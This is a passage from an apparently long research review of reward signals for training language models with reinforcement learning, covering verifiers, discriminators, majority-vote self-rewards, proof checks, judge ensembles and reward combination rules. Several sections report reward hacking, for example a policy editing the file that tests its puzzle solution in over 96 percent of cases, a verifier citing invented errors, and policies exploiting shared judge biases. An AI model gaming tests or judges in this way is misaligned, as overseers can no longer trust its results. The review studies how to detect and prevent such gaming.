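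Some of this gain may come from the policy's training data instead of the critic, because the later pairs in the three-round version came from an improved policy, while all of the single-round pairs came from the original one. A separate test gives clearer evidence that a critic should match its policy. Kim and colleagues trained critics for three policies and used each critic to help the same 8-billion-parameter model. The critic trained for that model improved it by 3.6 points, while the critics trained for smaller models improved it by 2.8 and 2.3.

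The judge that rewarded the critic was a 120-billion-parameter language model that stayed frozen throughout. If the critic and the policy had both learned to exploit the judge without improving the writing, retraining the critic would not have fixed this. The human comparison is some evidence that this didn't happen.

### A verifier that checks the verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) had to train an arbiter for mathematical proofs, where an answer key is of little use because a correct conclusion can follow from a faulty argument. Human experts gave each proof a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound apart from minor gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. A language model then learned to act as the verifier by listing a proof's problems and predicting its score. Apart from a check on the format, its reward was

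1 − |predicted score − expert score|

This reward has a loophole. If experts gave a proof 0.5, the verifier could predict 0.5, justify it with an error that wasn't in the proof, and still earn the full reward. The developers had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, then used these grades to train a second verifier, which checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the predicted score. They multiply the first verifier's reward by the second one's grade, so a correct score supported by an invented error earns little or nothing.

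With this change, the average quality of the first verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its score predictions stayed as accurate. The second verifier provided both these quality grades and the training reward, so some of the increase could reflect the second verifier's errors.

The first verifier then provided the reward for a model that writes proofs. As that model improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new training examples. To label a new proof, the developers ran the first verifier many times and had the second verifier check every analysis that reported a problem. If the second verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported problems, the proof received a 1. The developers sent unclear cases to human experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training,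 this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

Given a lot of computation for each problem, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam. A policy can therefore reach a very high level with a retrained verifier, but we can't tell how much the retraining contributed because there is no matching run with the verifier frozen.

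### Steadying a discriminator

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, return to the GAN's kind of referee and combine it with a verifier. Their method, VARL, trains a discriminator to tell the policy's outputs from human-written examples or other demonstrations. The reward is

verifier's verdict (0 or 1) × discriminator's probability that the output is a demonstration

An output that fails the verifier gets no reward, however human it looks. Among outputs that pass, the discriminator penalizes traits that are more common in the policy's writing than in human writing. Suppose half of the policy's stories are ominous but only a tenth of human stories are. Judging by tone alone, an ideal discriminator gives an ominous story a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, of being human-written, and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. Ominous stories then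 get less reward until they are no more common than in human writing. A frozen discriminator could not adjust its scores as the policy changed.

The method did well on a task designed to invite reward hacking, where the model could either solve an arithmetic puzzle or edit the file that tested its solution. With the verifier alone, the policy edited the file in more than 96 percent of cases, even with a KL penalty. With VARL, it did so in 1 percent of cases, and the share of puzzles it actually solved rose from 20 to 60 percent. Hacking increased briefly around step 30, then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacking became common, the discriminator learned to recognize it as the policy's work. This requires demonstrations that mostly show the right behavior, although 10 percent of theirs contained the same hack.

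A discriminator that is too good causes a different problem. If it can identify every one of the policy's outputs, they all get a probability near zero and the policy has almost nothing to learn from. Damani and colleagues used several measures to keep the two in balance:

- The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps, so that its early scores are not arbitrary.
- It sees only those policy outputs that pass the verifier, because its scores have no effect on the others.
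- Half of the policy outputs it trains on are recent and half are a random sample from the whole run. This discourages it from forgetting old tricks, which the policy could otherwise bring back.
- It updates only when its accuracy on the latest outputs is below 80 percent.

The last measure is the opposite of training the referee as hard as possible. Damani and colleagues don't separate the effects of these four measures, but they do test what text to give the discriminator. When the discriminator was given full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training, much like the circling in the one-parameter GAN. When it was given short summaries of plot, style and tone instead, training was steadier and the policy received more reward from the verifier. The researchers say these efforts reduced the instability of adversarial training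 but did not eliminate it.

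## The learner as its own judge: majority votes and self-confidence

Retrained verifiers and discriminators still need outside evidence, such as an answer key or examples of human writing. Without it, developers can compute the reward from the model's own outputs. Two common rewards are agreement with the model's most frequent answer and the model's confidence in what it writes.

### How a model grades itself

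Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train a model on the very questions it will face in a test, but without the answers. For each question:

1. The model writes 64 responses, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The most frequent answer becomes the label, even if only a few responses gave it.
3. The method keeps 32 of the responses. Each earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if not.
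4. GRPO updates the model as if the label came from an answer key.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) also uses GRPO, but its reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response. With a two-token vocabulary, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 score 0.09, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. The score does not depend on whether the likely token is right, so a model could earn more for concluding with near-certainty that 7 × 8 is 54 than for reaching 56 hesitantly.

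### Accurate rewards that point the wrong way

If 5 of the 64 responses share a wrong answer, 2 are right, and the other 57 each give a different wrong answer, the answer with 5 votes becomes the label.

| Responses | Number | Reward from the vote | Correct reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong majority answer | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Right answer | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Scattered errors | 57 | 0 | 0 |

The vote gives the correct reward to 57 of the 64 responses, or 89 percent. But it accepts 5 of the 62 wrong answers and rejects both right ones, so J = 1 − 0.08 − 1 = −0.08. GRPO gives the five accepted answers an advantage of about +3.4 and every other response −0.29, so it discourages the two right responses as much as the 57 other wrong ones.

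This is close to what happens in practice. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one TTRL run, only 37 percent of the majority answers were right, yet 92 percent of the rewards were. Most of that accuracy comes from wrong answers that don't match the majority and so correctly earn no reward, and it disappears as the policy becomes more consistent. Suppose 60 of the 64 responses later give the wrong majority answer, 2 give the right answer and 2 give other wrong answers. Only the last 2 are then rewarded correctly, although the label hasn't changed.

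### Early gains

Despite this, TTRL worked well at first. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the AIME 2024 contest and from 35.6 to 68.1 percent on the easier AMC contest. Some of the test questions may have been in this model's training data, but a Llama model with 8 billion parameters also improved, from 4.6 to 10.0 percent on AIME. On graduate-level science questions, however, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

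The trained models were also more accurate than the votes used to train them. On MATH-500, the majority vote over 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 66.4 percent of the time before training and 85.2 percent afterwards. This is puzzling if we consider each question separately, because a vote can only return the answer the model already gives most often.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain it by looking at whole batches. All questions share the same parameters, and in typical batches a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest comes from the other questions. If the errors from B questions point in unrelated directions, their sum grows as √B, while the part of the signal that the questions share grows as B. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the shared part became larger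 than the summed errors beyond about 50 questions, and the training batches had 256. In the first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but Wilson and colleagues estimate that the update still raised the expected true reward on 82 percent of those 76.

The next experiment changed the structure of the errors while keeping the error rate fixed. Reversing 20 percent of the true rewards at random left the direction of the expected update unchanged, with a cosine of about 1 to the true update. Reversing the same share according to response length lowered the cosine to 0.29, and reversing 31 percent this way made it negative. Majority voting behaved like the random errors. Self-certainty, which favors a certain kind of response on every question, had a cosine of 0.90, or 0.97 after a correction for length.

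These results concern individual updates and runs of about 20 steps. Even in these short runs, training on true answers raised the accuracy of the 64-answer majority on MATH-500 from 74.7 to 84.5 percent, while training on votes raised it only to 77.2 percent. The voting errors also accumulated across steps slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

### What happens in longer runs

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that rewards of this kind mainly sharpen preferences the model already has. Let p be the share of responses that give the majority answer and β the weight of the KL penalty. If training on one vote continued until it had nothing more to gain, the new share would be

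p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the probability of the answer that got 5 of 64 votes would rise from 8 percent to 19, 39, 63, 82 and then 93 percent over five rounds. The penalty in this analysis measures distance from the latest policy, not the original one, so it limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. Real training makes only part of the calculated change in each round.

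He and colleagues prove that the policy ends up always giving its initial majority answer if the majority answer never changes and every update increases its share. The first condition can fail when training on one question changes the model's answers to others. In a run by Wilson and colleagues, the majority answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems at the start. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of them, although the model never trained on these problems.

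He et al. ran longer experiments, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Majority voting at first matched training on true answers, but then accuracy fell while the proxy reward kept rising. They tuned the settings of five internal rewards, but performance eventually declined in nearly all runs. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

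How training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the product of all the token probabilities in a response favors short responses, so the model's answers became too brief. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetitive text, since repeated words are easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty.

To see what a reward for low uncertainty reinforces, the researchers used it to train the model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, training only raised the model's confidence in its existing top answer, whether right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

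Over 600 steps, training collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. The model even improved on other contests after training on 32 problems chosen because their majority answers were almost all wrong. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the policy only locally. The policy moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. This would explain why TTRL, which trains on small test sets, looks more stable than the same reward on a large training set.

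Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model revisits the same questions until errors accumulate, but training on the set of 32 problems held up through 600 repetitions. That result doesn't fit so easily with the account based on cancelling errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no formal framework for when self-generated labels are reliable.

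### Slower or more varied self-judgment

When the policy judges itself by self-certainty, the evidence is mixed on whether a frozen copy is a safer judge than one that updates with the policy. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy learned to exploit a frozen scorer near step 100, while an updating scorer held up for 150 steps. In longer runs elsewhere, the updating version collapsed too. Updating may therefore only make the flaw harder to exploit for a while.

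A frozen copy that only votes never reads the policy's responses, so the policy can't influence its votes through wording, but the copy's labels stop improving. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current policy, yet gave far less of the true update.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries two ways to separate the vote from the responses it rewards. In the first, a larger model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to one version serves as the label for the other, so an answer that depends on the exact wording gets less reward. In the second, the votes come from a slowly updated copy of the policy, much like a target network. The copy moves 1 percent of the way toward the policy at each step at the start of training, and 0.01 percent at the end.

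They trained several models for about 300 steps. Rephrasing prevented collapse on one set of problems but not on a larger set of about 14,000. Training with the slow copy remained stable on both. On the larger set, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary voting scored 73.4 percent on MATH-500, compared with 73.8 with rephrasing, 77.8 with the slow copy and 83.6 with true answers. In other models, a copy that never updated did somewhat worse than a slow one, so some updating seems useful.

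Because these runs were much shorter than the 1,000 steps of He and colleagues' most stable runs, they are better evidence of delay than of prevention. Neither method can detect a mistake that the model has made throughout training and under every phrasing. Gupta and Joshi draw the same conclusion about methods that add no outside signal.

### Adding a proof check

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vote but checks the winning answer with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. If the check succeeds, responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Each group of eight responses needs only one check.

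A correct answer can fail the check, because the system may have mistranslated the question or failed to find a proof. When the check fails, a fallback rule mostly ignores the majority answer and rewards the more popular of the remaining answers. For example, if five responses give the unproved answer, two give another and one gives a third, their rewards are about −0.002, +0.11 and −0.20, respectively.

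The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics, programming and general ability.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof check, no reward if it fails | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof check, majority vote if it fails | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof check, JURY-RL's fallback | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |

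The full method did about as well as training on true answers. Chen and colleagues also emphasize the fourth row, where adding a proof check to majority voting seems to make it worse. They argue that rewarding an unproved majority strengthens false agreement.

But plain majority voting does that too. The rewards in the second and fourth rows are identical as described, since the majority answer earns 1 whether or not the check succeeds. Yet the two rows differ by 4 and 7 points on the two Qwen models, which must be due to chance or an unstated difference in the set-up. Those gaps are larger than JURY-RL's lead over majority voting on any of the three models, so the size of its benefit is quite uncertain.

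The proof check isn't perfect either. On the training problems, 84.5 percent of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 75.9 percent for a language-model judge. Lean can verify a proof of the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement faithfully translates the question.

### Buying labels for a fifth of the problems

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that a developer can get true answers for only 20 percent of the problems. They compare ways of choosing those problems, and use majority votes as the answers to the rest. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

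| Source of labels | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Votes, plus true answers for a random fifth | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Votes, plus true answers for the most misleading fifth | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers only | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

True answers for randomly chosen problems barely changed the scores and did not prevent collapse. The third row ranks problems in hindsight, by the distance between the advantages computed from the vote and those computed from the true answer. For the group of 64 responses above, this distance is about 11.6. It would be 8 if none of the responses were right and 0 if the majority were right. A true answer is therefore most useful when some of the policy's responses reach it but the vote selects another answer.

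CARE, the paper's practical method, has to predict this distance before buying an answer. It trains two small classifiers on the answers already bought, using features such as response length and how the votes are spread. It then keeps the votes that seem most reliable, buys answers where a correction should matter most, and drops the remaining problems.

Dropping bad votes seems to be an important part of the benefit. For the random choice, the hindsight choice and two simpler rules, training on the bought answers alone worked better than also training on votes for the other problems. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained on votes but used the answer key to remove the wrong ones, and this alone stabilized training. The table reports scores from each run's best checkpoint, which leaves out much of the damage from collapse.

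### Weak evidence as extra votes

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a much less reliable check. A language model turns each response into a short Python program and runs it. If the output matches the response's answer, that response gets several votes instead of one.

According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25 to 39 percent of the answers this check confirms are correct. The check can still help if it confirms a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose that, in the group of 64, it confirms both right responses, one of the five that share the wrong majority answer, and four scattered errors. Only 2 of the 7 confirmed responses are correct. But if each confirmed response counts as five votes, the right answer gets 10, the former majority answer gets 9, and no other answer gets more than 5.

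The method outperformed TTRL on all 15 combinations of model and test. Average gains ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 points per model and were usually largest on the hardest test. The small gains are less certain because some of the TTRL scores were taken from the original paper rather than rerun. Using the same check to discard unconfirmed answers made training worse, perhaps because it removed too many correct answers that the tool had failed to confirm.

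### Is independence the cause?

All three methods use information that the policy didn't produce, and all three reportedly work better than voting alone. The experiments don't establish that self-judgment fails because the judge isn't independent of the learner, since each one also changes how accurate the labels are. JURY-RL also handles unproved answers differently, and CARE trains on fewer problems.

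Some results suggest that independence is not the whole explanation. Training still collapsed with true answers for a random fifth of the problems, even though those answers are fully independent of the policy. When Wang and colleagues removed the wrong votes, training was stable, although the policy had produced every remaining label itself. They needed the answer key to find the wrong votes, so outside information did help, but by making the labels more accurate.

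A model can also judge itself usefully when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The same model wrote an expression and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. The accuracy of these judgments fell around step 200 but then recovered, and the true reward kept rising. The smaller untrained model managed this with only one of two prompts, so the result is fragile.

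A cleaner test would compare training on the policy's own votes with training on votes from an unrelated model that is equally accurate on the same questions, and continue until one run collapsed. If only the policy's own votes caused collapse, their lack of independence from the policy would be the likely reason. Wilson and colleagues' comparison of random and rule-based errors comes closest because it holds the error rate fixed, but it measures single updates, and the researchers created the errors themselves.

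## Combining several rewards or judges

A developer with several imperfect signals, such as a verifier and a reward model, has to combine them into a single policy update. The combination rule can lose information that the separate signals contained.

### Rules for settling between signals

Suppose a policy earns one point for a correct answer and one for staying within a length limit. Three simple rules turn these points into a reward:

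| Rule | Correct, short | Correct, long | Wrong, short | Wrong, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate (length counts only if correct) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If rewards for correctness and brevity are added, a wrong short answer earns as much as a correct long one unless the developer weights the two rewards differently. Using the lowest score avoids this but gives no credit for a correct answer that is too long. A gate counts one signal only if another passes. VARL gates its reward by multiplying a verdict by a discriminator's score.

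A constraint sets a minimum for one signal and lets training raise the other as far as that minimum allows. For example, the policy might maximize correctness while keeping 90 percent of its answers within a length limit. Training can enforce this by raising the weight on the length penalty when fewer than 90 percent comply and lowering it when more do. The weight responds to answers the policy has already given, so it can overshoot, much as the discriminator did in the one-parameter GAN. A KL penalty with a fixed weight avoids this, but it is a weighted sum rather than a constraint, because it doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within a given distance of the reference policy.

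The remaining rule is to switch to whichever source is currently more reliable. This requires a way to measure reliability during training.

### What a sum can hide

Developers who use GRPO with several rewards usually add them up before comparing the answers in a group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can give very different groups the same advantages. Its alternative normalizes each reward within the group before adding the results. The table shows the advantages for three groups of two answers.

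| First answer | Second answer | Total points | Sum, then normalize | Normalize, then sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, long | Wrong, short | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| Wrong, long | Correct, short | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |
| Wrong, short | Correct, long | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

(Liu and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation, which gives 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2.)

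In the first two rows, summing first gives the second answer the same advantage whether it passes one test or both. GDPO keeps these cases distinct, then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

The third row shows a limit of the method. If all the totals are equal, one reward falls by exactly as much as the other rises from one answer to the next, so the normalized values cancel. Liu and colleagues give a group of three answers with equal totals as a case where GDPO still provides a signal, but with equal weights each answer's two advantages also add up to zero.

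Normalizing each reward separately makes more difference in larger groups. Suppose one of 16 answers is correct but long, eight are wrong but short, and seven are both wrong and long. Summing the rewards before normalizing gives the correct answer and the eight short ones the same advantage, +0.88. GDPO gives the correct answer +2.87 and the short ones +0.74, because dividing each reward by its own standard deviation boosts a reward that few answers earn. If the one "correct" verdict is a false positive, GDPO boosts that wrong answer just as much.

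GDPO generally did better than GRPO in the experiments. On a task that required calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8 percent accuracy over five runs with GDPO, compared with 30.2 percent with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7 percent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. Models trained with GRPO but without its division by the standard deviation never learned the format, even though leaving out that step would also distinguish the first two rows of the table.

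The mathematics experiment shows more about stability. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 500 steps with one reward for correctness and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, but under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps. On AIME 2024, the model scored 29.8 percent before training, 23.1 after GRPO and 29.4 after GDPO. GDPO thus kept nearly all of the model's original accuracy on this test while cutting the share of overlong answers from 91.5 to 6.5 percent.

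### Why a gate can work better than a smaller weight

If a policy overemphasizes length, giving length less weight may have little effect unless the cut is large. In a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

GRPO's formula partly explains why the weights had little effect. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only by the weighted length point, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. On hard questions, the policy therefore learns to be brief just as fast with a small weight as with a large one. This doesn't explain why the weights also had little effect in GDPO, which applies them after normalizing within the group. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the length reward being much easier to earn.

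A gate that rewarded brevity only for correct answers worked better. It raised the GDPO-trained model's AIME score from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, above the 55.4 percent it scored before training. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent, still far below the original 85.6 percent. With GRPO, the gate raised accuracy from 50.2 to 53.3 percent but left 29.2 percent of answers over the limit.

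### Does a second judge help?

Another way to combine signals is to ask two judges the same question and accept an answer only if both do. If each judge accepts a wrong answer with probability f, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

With f = 0.1, this is 1 percent if the errors are independent and 5.5 percent if they correlate at 0.5. But the rule also rejects a correct answer whenever either judge does. The table assumes that each judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of correct answers, with the same correlation.

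| Rule | False positives | False negatives | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 10% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Both must accept, independent errors | 1% | 19% | 0.80 |
| Both must accept, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% | 0.80 |
| Two of three must accept, independent errors | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.94 |

With these error rates, requiring both judges to accept leaves J unchanged, because the false negative rate rises by as much as the false positive rate falls. The rule can still help, since false positives did much more damage than false negatives in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. A majority vote of three independent judges reduces both kinds of error.

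These rates hold only until the policy starts to exploit wrong answers that both judges accept. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that used four language models' average confidence that a solution was correct as the reward. One was the policy itself, and the other three were frozen models from different developers. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator. Accuracy on school mathematics improved at first but fell with longer training, while the average reward kept rising.

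### Ensembles of reward models

The idea of averaging away a judge's mistakes is older than these experiments. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested it in Gao and colleagues' set-up with a "gold" reward model. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining the scores:

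- the average
- the lowest score, the rule TD3 applies to its twin critics
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement, measured by the variance of the scores

Suppose all five models give a good answer 1.5, while four of them give a bad answer 1 and the fifth gives it 5. Averaging the scores ranks the bad answer higher, by 1.8 to 1.5. Taking the lowest score ranks the good answer higher, by 1.5 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the average also ranks the good answer higher, by 1.5 to 0.52.

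Coste and colleagues also reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, true reward then declined under the plain average but not under the two cautious rules, even with 12,500 samples. All three improved the final result over a single reward model, by up to about 75 percent. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially lowered performance.

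Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They asked how different the reward models in an ensemble have to be, using human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, made five reward models from each, and compared ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

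Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained differently. When such an ensemble picked the best of several summaries, a larger reward model rated its choice above the starting policy's summary 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3 percent for a single reward model. Measured quality was also least likely to fall during reinforcement learning when the ensemble's models had different pretraining. Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found the lowest-score rule worse overall, although it was slightly better than the average with smaller reward models on one task.

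Even the more varied ensembles shared some mistakes. In the preference data, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers used a list format. After training against the ensemble, the policy used one in about half of its answers. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. None of the combination rules can correct a mistake that every member shares. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the resulting policy converges to the best one, but if the models share a bias, it converges to the policy that is best under the biased reward.

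### Nine judges, about two votes

Using models from different companies might seem to solve this problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with their majority. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

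k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates were predicted to reach 94 percent. The best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time. On two similar datasets and a test of answer preferences, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, though a developer would need correct labels to identify that judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

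Choosing one judge per family didn't help, and the three most correlated pairs came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Standard methods for weighting votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights.

Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was also worth only about two judges on the preference test, which had definite correct answers. The experiment involved no training, so it can't show how fast a policy would find the mistakes these judges share. It also used models such as GPT-4o, which are now much less capable than the best models.

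A developer can't find shared errors by looking for disagreement among the judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this with a simple substitution in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If every judge scores an answer 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every judge scoring 3 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so the developer needs outside information to tell the cases apart.

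Shared errors matter more when the policy searches for high scores. If judges' errors have a standard deviation of 1 and roughly follow a bell curve, Afrin and Shihab show that the best-scoring of K answers is overrated on average by at most

√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the panel's average error. For the best of 100 answers, this limit is about 3.0 with one judge and 1.0 with nine independent judges. With nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.39, it is about 2.1. The bound assumes that the errors don't get worse as the search continues, which is just what happens in reward hacking.

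If a developer checks the panel against one stronger judge, that judge's errors look exactly like errors shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab propose two outside checks whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge. The developer estimates the panel's errors once with each check and calculates how the two sets of estimates vary together. Random errors that affect only one check then cancel out on average.

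### Consulting a weaker judge only when needed

When one source is clearly more trustworthy than another, the developer can give it priority. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) combines a verifier for final answers with a step-level reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The verifier is more reliable, but it provides no training signal for GRPO when every answer in a group fails. Before training, the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics dataset.

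VeriGate uses the verifier alone whenever a group contains both correct and wrong answers. If all the answers are wrong, it uses the step-level model. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores, so steps that score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 get credits of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.8. VeriGate then normalizes these credits across the group. The table shows the small model's accuracy in percent after training.

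| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Product of step scores only | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| VeriGate's step credits, without the gate | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

When the product of step scores was the whole reward, accuracy fell to less than half of what the verifier alone achieved. The policy trained this way tended to write long, highly structured solutions that scored well but reached wrong answers. Adding the gate to the same scores prevented the drop in accuracy, so most of the recovery comes from the gate rather than from VeriGate's finer credit for each step. In another test, adding the verifier's verdict to every step score, with weights from 0 to 1, brought no consistent improvement.

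The collapse did not recur in a 7-billion-parameter model, where training on step scores alone lowered results by at most a little over 1 point on each of these three tests. This may be because training changed only a small set of added weights, rather than because the model was larger.

VeriGate's average gain over the verifier alone was about 3 points for the small model and 1.6 for the larger one. The paper's headline gains of 20 and 12 percent look larger because they average the relative gains on six tests, so a few extra solutions on a small, hard contest can raise them a lot. On the hardest problems, the reward comes only from the step-level model, and Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores matched correctness least well on those problems.

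### Switching to the more reliable source

Researchers have studied learned switching for decades, though usually to improve something other than training stability. Ortega, Koppel and Argamon (2001), in *Arbitrating Among Competing Classifiers Using Learned Referees*, trained a referee for each of several classifiers to predict where that classifier was reliable. Using the most reliable classifier for each example was significantly more accurate than voting. Models of the brain use a similar idea to choose between habit, which is fast, and planning, which adapts better to change. In Fard and Trappenberg's *A Novel Model for Arbitration between Planning and Habitual Control Systems* (2017), a simulated robot arm follows habit if its last reward prediction was accurate enough and plans otherwise. This helped it cope with changes in its surroundings and with blocked vision. Kim, Lee and colleagues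 (2020), in *On the Reliability and Generalizability of Brain-inspired Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, cite evidence that part of the prefrontal cortex tracks the reliability of both systems. Their model, fitted to data from 82 people, beat random choice on nine of ten changing tasks, while the best model from outside this family did so on six. Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, reported faster learning and safer exploration in simulated navigation, but their system also included learned responses to warning cues.

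*EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) switches between PPO's critic and GRPO's group average as the baseline. For each group of answers, it calculates the critic's explained variance. It uses the critic if this is positive and the group average otherwise.

To see why zero is the right threshold, let e be the variance of the critic's errors, s the variance of the true expected reward across the situations the policy meets, and n the remaining randomness in the rewards. The advantages have variance n + e with the critic and n + s with a constant average. In this simplified model,

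explained variance = (s − e) / (s + n)

With s = 0.09 and n = 0.16, a critic with e = 0.04 lowers the variance of the advantages from 0.25 to 0.20, which gives an explained variance of 0.2. A critic with e = 0.16 raises it to 0.32, which gives an explained variance of −0.28.

The table shows the best success rate each method reached, in percent.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
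| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 31.4 | 15.6 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake (crossing a slippery grid) | 61.1 | 23.4 | 68.4 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 25.2 | 14.3 | 30.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 37.3 | 37.9 | 41.6 |

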